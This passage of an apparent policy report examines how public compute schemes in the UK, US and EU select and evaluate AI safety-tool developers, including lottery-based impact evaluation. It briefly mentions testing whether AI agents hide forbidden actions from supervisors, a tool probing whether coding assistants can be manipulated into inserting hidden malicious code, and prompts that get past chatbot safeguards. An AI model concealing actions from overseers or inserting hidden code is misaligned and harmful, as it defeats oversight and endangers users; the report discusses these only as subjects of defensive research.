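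A startup can get compute without selling shares. But founders have reason to be cautious about compute that comes with a right of first refusal, which lets Sovereign AI claim a future investment before the company offers it to anyone else. Other investors may hesitate to spend weeks studying a company if the government can then take the deal. Each Sovereign AI investment is £1 million to £10 million on market terms, according to the fund's *Backing British AI Startups*.

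Government ownership is more awkward for an assurance company than for a drug company. A startup that tests coding agents might have to assess Cosine's agents, and the same fund could own part of both companies. The startup would at least need to tell its customers about the shared owner. A contract might suit it better. Under Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, suppliers keep their intellectual property, and the government becomes a customer instead of an owner. The scheme, which includes the challenge on safe AI agents, can spend up to £180 million, compared with £100 million in September.

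### Selection built for speed

NAIRR gives teams quick access to computing for short trials. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from the University of California, Riverside, describes two kinds of award. A "startup project" (meaning a project that is starting, not a startup company) needs a one-page description, takes about two weeks to review and lasts up to three months. A longer research project needs a proposal of five to ten pages, which NAIRR reviews in monthly or quarterly rounds.

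Regular application rounds matter more to safety developers than a few weeks' difference in review time. If someone publishes a new attack on AI agents in September, a team that wants to build a defence can apply to NAIRR that autumn, but it would have missed the UK's open access call in July.

The EU's AI Factories, which combine public supercomputers with training and advice, offer companies three sizes of award. Under the terms EuroHPC set in 2025, the Playground track gave newcomers up to 5,000 GPU hours, and the Fast Lane gave more experienced companies up to 50,000. Companies could apply to either at any time and expect an answer within days. The Large Scale track, for requests above 50,000 hours, had regular cut-off dates, and decisions took about two weeks. An evaluation startup could have applied to any of the three as an ordinary AI company, provided it was based in an eligible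 country.

An accelerator chooses companies as well as projects and gives them more help. Rojas (2026), in *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*, reports that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's accelerator moved from a pilot to full operation in October 2026. It gives Spanish startups mentoring, training and time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The AI Factory that runs it has delivered more than 800 services since April 2025, though a "service" could be a training session or a large award.

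The Barcelona programme named three of its pilot companies "AI Champions". They work on water networks, heart disease and AI assistants for pharmaceutical sales, and all three also belong to Nvidia's startup programme. Companies can now reach some of the AI Factory's services through Nvidia's website. This is convenient, but a public programme should make sure that a startup with no connection to Nvidia has the same chance.

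Fast decisions are less informed, because a reviewer can't learn much from a one-page application. Two weeks may be enough to check that a team knows how to use GPUs, but not to decide whether its evaluation could reveal dangerous capabilities. Fast routes therefore work best for small, low-risk awards. A team with a riskier project could still get a quick decision on a harmless trial while specialists examine the rest.

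### Scoring an evaluation startup

Imagine a startup with six employees that tests whether AI agents hide forbidden actions from the people supervising them. It wants to run 40 open-weight models through 500 tasks, ten times each. If each attempt takes 0.3 GPU hours, the project needs:

40 × 500 × 10 × 0.3 = 60,000 GPU hours

So far the company has mostly used model credits, plus about 1,000 hours on rented GPUs. It will release the tests for free and charge banks to run them on the banks' own agents. We assume it can pay its share of the project's costs.

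| Scheme and criterion | The startup's case | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open access: priority area | Has to present its tests as software for scientific discovery | Weak |
| Open access: ambition or opportunity | Would compare far more models than it could afford to test alone | Strong |
| Open access: GPU record and dependence on scale | Short record, and more hours buy wider coverage instead of a bigger model | Weak |
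| Open access: ethics | Has a plan for handling dangerous results | Strong |
| Sovereign AI: strategic relevance | Works in a named focus area | Strong |
| Sovereign AI: path to growth | Has a service to sell, but gives away the tests | Fair |
| Sovereign AI: technical quality and ambition | Good team and a new method | Strong |
| Sovereign AI: material compute need | Wants 6% of the largest award | Weak |

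Under the open access guidance, a four-star proposal can have only very minor weaknesses. A careful reviewer would probably give the startup's proposal three stars, the rating for meeting most of the criteria acceptably. If three of its five reviewers gave three stars and two gave four, it would average 3.4. An equally good materials laboratory with a long record of using GPUs might get four stars from every reviewer. Under the guidance, reviewers must also treat anything unclear as a weakness, because they can't ask questions. This is harder on the startup, since a materials scientist is more likely to misunderstand a test for deceptive AI agents than a simulation of a battery.

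An earlier call also considered applicants' GPU use. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public research groups a week to apply, just before Isambard-AI was fully running. Applicants answered 17 questions, and a panel of AI researchers looked for earlier GPU use and some evidence that the group was held back by a lack of compute rather than expertise. That made sense for a new machine that needed experienced users quickly. A year later, UKRI used a similar test in a call that was also open to companies.

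An interpretability group that has already studied small models on GPUs and wants to study one with 405 billion parameters could easily show that its progress depends on scale. The criterion mainly hurts developers who build evaluations, scanners and small monitors. The startup could use a Gateway award to improve its record before applying for more, but that would take months, and the startup's work still wouldn't be in a priority area.

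### Better wording, and whether it lowers standards

UKRI could remove most of these disadvantages with three changes to the next call:

- **Priority areas:** add tools for testing, monitoring, explaining, securing or auditing AI systems.
- **Readiness:** ask for evidence that the team can use the hours it requests, such as earlier GPU projects, a successful trial or an engineer with relevant experience.
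- **Need:** ask what the hours would make possible, such as a larger model, more reliable results or wider tests, and why a cheaper method wouldn't work.

One objection is that admitting teams without a record of GPU use lowers standards. Such a record is hard to fake, and teams without one may waste hours learning to use the machine. Applying the readiness and need criteria to three invented applicants is one way to test this objection.

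| Applicant | Current wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation startup, after a successful trial on three models | Weak | Strong |
| A safety team with no trial and no experienced engineer | Weak | Weak |
| A laboratory with a long GPU record that wants to train a bigger model but can't say what it would learn | Probably strong | Weak |

Under the new wording, reviewers would still reject the unprepared safety team, and they would hold the laboratory to a stricter standard. Their job would be harder, because they would have to judge a trial instead of checking a number. UKRI could make it easier by giving applicants a few hundred free hours on Isambard-AI to run the trial, so that the machine's staff could confirm that the software works.

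Adding a priority area, by contrast, would displace some good science projects. Giving safety tools 5% of an 8-million-hour budget would provide 400,000 hours, enough for six projects like the startup's. This would change the government's priorities without lowering the quality threshold, and ministers should defend it on those grounds.

A safety theme would also need suitable reviewers. Under distributed review, applicants review each other's proposals, so a call that attracts few safety developers will have few reviewers who understand the safety proposals. UKRI also doesn't let applicants review proposals in their own pool. With ten safety applicants, it could put five in each of two pools and have each group review the other's work, so that every safety proposal gets five informed reviews. With fewer than ten, it would have to borrow reviewers from AISI or a university. UKRI (2026) is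 already using distributed review for a funding call on explainable AI, which should show whether the method suits this kind of subject.

Sovereign AI needs a smaller change. The fund could judge a company's need for compute against its budget instead of against other companies' requests. At £2 to £4 an hour, the startup's 60,000 hours would cost £120,000 to £240,000, which could be a large part of a six-person company's annual spending. As an investor, the fund can still reasonably expect a path to growth, so a team that gives everything away should apply elsewhere.

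UKRI could test the new wording before adopting it by copying the Volkswagen trial and having two groups of reviewers score the same proposals, one with the current criteria and one with the new ones. If the new wording mostly promoted teams whose trials had failed, UKRI could drop it before using it to allocate compute.

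## Measuring whether the scheme worked

A compute scheme for safety tools works if it leads to useful tools that wouldn't otherwise have existed. The UK and US governments have both published results from their programmes, but most of these are counts of users or the users' own reports. Neither can show how much difference the compute made. UKRI could get much better evidence from the lotteries it already uses to allocate AIRR.

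### The first evaluation of AIRR

DSIT hired the consultancy London Economics in February 2025 to evaluate AIRR. The contract was worth £265,224, about 0.1% of the £250 million programme (Contracts Finder, 2025). DSIT wanted to know whether AIRR had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and "safer AI". The order form, DSIT's *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025), lists interviews, focus groups and several types of impact evaluation, but these are procurement categories and London Economics may not have used them all.

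BIST published the evaluation in November 2026. Salmon reports that it covers AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation, and that London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they spent getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

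The two-fifths figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. An "innovation" could be a new training method in an academic paper or a product with thousands of customers. The figure also depends on who answered. If only half the users had replied, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

London Economics' warning about capacity seems to have been right, as Isambard-AI now appears to be nearly full. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access in the machine's first year attracted requests for more time than was available. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that it runs at more than 90% of capacity. High use shows that people want free compute, but they would probably want it even if most of their projects failed.

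Project counts differ between sources. The University of Bristol reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year, far more than the 414 university projects in the evaluation. Bristol's count includes companies and public bodies, and the two counts probably cover different periods.

There is less information about companies and safety developers. According to Olson, roughly a quarter of Isambard-AI's time goes to companies, mostly small and medium-sized businesses. The University of Bristol lists safer and more secure AI among the machine's achievements but names no project, and Salmon reports no separate results for safety. Before the next evaluation, UKRI could ask every applicant whether the project would build a safety tool and, if so, which kind. Evaluators could then compare the hours the safety-tool projects used with what they produced.

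### The £6 return

BIST published a companion report on the economic returns from the UK's AI compute. Its central estimate is that each £1 of public spending returns £6. The estimate probably came from a £214,423 contract that DSIT gave London Economics in December 2025 to develop a way of measuring these benefits (Contracts Finder, 2025). Much of the £6 must be a forecast, because Isambard-AI only launched in July 2025 and research usually takes years to affect the economy.

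A similar estimate for an older machine shows how much such figures can depend on one assumption. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) puts the benefits of ARCHER2, a machine for general science, at £4.2 billion over five years. The costs were about £500 million, including £400 million of research funding, so the return was £8.30 for every £1 spent.

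About £3.7 billion of the benefits came from academic research, for example when companies used its results or did further research themselves. The other £517 million came from new companies, new products and trained staff who moved into industry. Without the research benefits, the return would have been about £1.03 for every £1. If the research had been worth half as much as London Economics estimated, the return would have been about £4.70.

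Public research often has large benefits that are hard to trace, so leaving them out would be wrong too. But the result depends heavily on how much an economist thinks academic research is worth. If the £6 estimate for AI compute depends on a similar judgement, an official can't learn much from it about a particular kind of project.

Safety tools are especially hard to value by revenue because much of their benefit comes from preventing harm. Suppose a university releases a free scanner that saves 200 companies £10,000 each by finding flaws before attackers do. The scanner is worth £2 million but earns no revenue. A startup that earns £1 million from a worse scanner would look more successful by that measure.

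The £6 figure is also an average across all the UK's AI compute. An official choosing whether to give compute hours to an AI monitoring tool or a drug discovery project needs to know what each would add, which the average doesn't show.

### NAIRR after two years

NAIRR's results are also mostly counts. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that by early 2026 NAIRR had supported over 600 research teams and 6,000 students, from every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. These figures show broad reach, which was one of NAIRR's aims.

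NSF also describes five projects, and three of them involve testing or understanding AI systems:

- **MalInstructCoder:** Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built this tool to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while their work still looked normal. They found a new type of security risk.
- **National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF):** This is the shared service for studying the insides of large models. It used NAIRR resources and a supercomputer in Illinois.
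- **KnotGym:** A Cornell University team built a simulated 3D environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots. The systems handled simple untying well but did worse as the knots became more complex.

MalInstructCoder and NDIF are clearly safety tools. KnotGym would be a poor fit for compute reserved for safety. It is an evaluation, but it mainly measures how well AI understands physical objects, and NSF expects its results to guide advances in robotics.

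NSF chose these examples to show the programme at its best, so we can't infer from them how many NAIRR projects build safety tools or how many of those tools work. The MalInstructCoder result is more informative than a count of users because an evaluator could ask the companies that make coding assistants whether they already knew about the weakness and whether they have fixed it.

### What would have happened without the compute

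Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they couldn't have done without free access. That figure may be too high, because users who want more free compute have a reason to say they need it, and even honest users may not know what they would have done without it. Some would have rented chips, used a smaller model or found a collaborator with a cluster.

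The same problem affects the finding that two-fifths of AIRR users reported innovations. The compute made a big difference if only a tenth of similar teams would have produced an innovation without AIRR, but no difference if two-fifths would have.

Evaluators sometimes compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. An evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which supported business research, measured progress in technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from basic idea to working product (UKRI, 2026). Funded projects moved up by about 2.4 levels on average across 12 of the fund's programmes. In the four programmes that reported a comparison, unsuccessful applicants typically advanced 1.5 levels less than successful ones.

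This is better than asking only the winners, but the fund was supposed to choose the best projects. The winners may have had better ideas or more experienced staff, so some of the 1.5-level gap might have appeared even without the money.

### Learning from the lottery

UKRI can avoid this problem when it draws lots among AIRR's middle-tier proposals. Because the draw is random, the winners and losers should be similar on average in talent, money and ambition. If winners later produce working tools more often than losers, the compute is probably the reason. UKRI only has to keep a list of everyone in the draw and check on both groups later.

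The main difficulty is the number of projects. Suppose a lottery has 30 winners and 30 losers, and 40% of the losers succeed. An evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a four in five chance of detecting a real one. The smallest difference that meets both conditions is roughly:

2.8 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the losers and winners, and n is the number of projects in each group. With p₁ at 40%, p₂ at 75% and n at 30, the formula gives 33 percentage points. A more exact calculation gives 35, so the winners' success rate would have to be about 75%. At those rates, 12 of the 30 losers would succeed, compared with 22 or 23 of the 30 winners.

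If compute raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, which would be a good result, an evaluator with 60 projects would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. Officials shouldn't conclude from one inconclusive lottery that the compute was wasted.

#### Pooling several calls

Pooling the results of several calls makes smaller effects detectable. The table assumes each call adds 30 winners and 30 losers, and that 40% of the losers succeed.

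| Calls | Winners and losers | Smallest winners' success rate that evaluators could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of each | 75% |
| 2 | 60 of each | 65% |
| 4 | 120 of each | 58% |
| 10 | 300 of each | 51% |

UKRI can't pool the results of different calls and compare all the winners with all the losers. Suppose two calls each receive 40 proposals, and the compute makes no difference in either. In the first, 30 proposals win, and 60% of both winners and losers succeed. In the second, 10 win, and 20% of both groups succeed. Pooling the calls gives winners a success rate of 50% and losers 30%, purely because more of the winners came from the stronger call.

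Evaluators can avoid this mistake by comparing winners with losers within each draw and then averaging the differences. The open access call divided proposals into pools with separate budgets, so even one call can contain several draws. UKRI would also need to define success the same way every time and check each group after the same interval.

#### Losers who find compute elsewhere

Some losing applicants will get compute elsewhere. If an award raises the success rate from 40% to 75%, and a third of the losing applicants buy or borrow the same amount of compute, their group's success rate rises to about 52%. The gap between winners and losers shrinks from 35 points to 23. The smaller figure is still useful because it measures what the public scheme added beyond what teams could get without it.

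The losers could also show whether the 87% figure is believable. If it applied to middle-tier projects, only about four of 30 losers would manage to do the work anyway. If ten or more did, users had probably exaggerated how much they needed AIRR.

Rejected applicants, however, have little reason to answer follow-up questions. Suppose 20 of the 30 reply and eight of those have succeeded. The success rate for all 30 could then be anywhere from 27% to 60%, a range too wide to be much use. UKRI could make a short follow-up a condition of applying, pay people for their time, and look for public papers and software.

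#### A lottery for safety tools

Few of the projects in a general AIRR lottery will be safety tools. If there were six among 60, the results would be almost no evidence of whether compute helps safety developers. A lottery also measures the effect only on proposals in the draw. The best proposals, if they are accepted without a draw, may benefit more from the compute, or may have been able to get it elsewhere.

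A safety-themed call could provide better evidence. If reviewers judged 60 small proposals good enough, UKRI could draw lots for 30 awards of 20,000 hours each. The awards would use 600,000 hours, about 1.3% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The call would have to attract enough good applicants, and UKRI shouldn't lower its standards to fill the draw.

If 60 teams were ready but UKRI didn't want to turn half of them away, it could randomise when each one started. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests this method for AI systems that departments use themselves, and it would suit compute too. Half the teams could start in January and half in July, and evaluators could compare the two groups in June. Evaluators would learn about early results but not whether the tools lasted, because both groups would have compute from July.

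When a lottery isn't possible, the same guidance suggests comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. If reviewers' average scores decided who got an award, a losing proposal with 3.5 stars might be almost as good as a winning one with 3.6. But only a few proposals would be close enough to the cut-off, so UKRI would have to pool even more calls.

### What counts as success for a safety tool

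All these comparisons require a measure of success. Papers and downloads are easy to count, but a paper can describe a tool nobody uses, and automated systems can generate thousands of downloads by fetching a new copy of a tool every time they run. Four other measures are more informative, although developers could manipulate all of them.

#### Adoption by developers or auditors

A safety tool is more likely to be useful if someone outside the team relies on it. Developers could claim adoption when a friend at another company has tried the tool once, so UKRI could ask for the name of an organisation that used it in a real decision, such as whether to release a model, and contact a random sample of these organisations. Companies that don't want to reveal which security tools they use could confirm this in confidence.

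Even genuine adoption can be misleading. Auditors paid by their clients may prefer a test that most clients pass, so a lenient test could become more popular than a strict one.

#### Flaws found and fixed

For scanners, monitors and evaluations, an evaluator can count the flaws each tool finds in other people's systems. If the count affects a team's chance of another award, the team has a reason to report trivial flaws or divide one flaw into many. If a scanner finds 1,000 prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards for the same reason, they should count as one flaw.

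The system's owner or an independent specialist should confirm each flaw and judge how serious it is. Evaluators should record fixes separately, because a tool's developer can't force another company to repair its model. They also need to test a fix with new versions of the attack, in case the company has only blocked the exact prompts in the report.

This measure doesn't suit every safety tool. An interpretability library may help researchers understand a model for years before anyone uses it to find a flaw.

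#### Independent replication

Replication means another team gets the same result. The weakest version is to rerun the original code on the original data. This would catch a calculation error, but it wouldn't show that a monitor only works on the examples its developers chose. Officials should pick the second team themselves and have it try the tool on a model or dataset the developers haven't seen.

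Repeating some of a project's tests needn't take much compute. The evaluation startup in the previous section planned to use 60,000 GPU hours to test 40 models. Repeating the tests on four of them would take 6,000 GPU hours, less than a Gateway award.

#### Survival after the subsidy

A tool that disappears as soon as free compute ends has probably done little good, unless another tool uses its ideas. But a developer can make abandoned software look active with a trivial update every month. A startup can also survive by dropping its safety product and selling something else.

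A good test of a funded tool is to install it a year after the award ends and try it on a model released in the meantime. If it still works, someone has probably maintained it, or it was designed well enough to need little maintenance. Revenue is a reasonable extra measure for a commercial monitor but not for a free one. Some evaluations should be retired after a year because every leading model gets nearly full marks on them, so whoever assesses the scheme would need to find out why a tool was no longer used.

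#### Choosing the measure in advance

Departments can manipulate results too. If the compute had no effect and officials test all four measures separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 19%. Officials could then publish that result and ignore the others.

UKRI should publish its definition of success before it draws lots. For a call on monitors and scanners, a tool might count as a success if it works on a new model a year after the award ends and at least one outside organisation confirms that it has used the tool in a real decision. The people who check this shouldn't know which teams won the lottery. Checking all 60 teams would take 120 working days, at two days per team.
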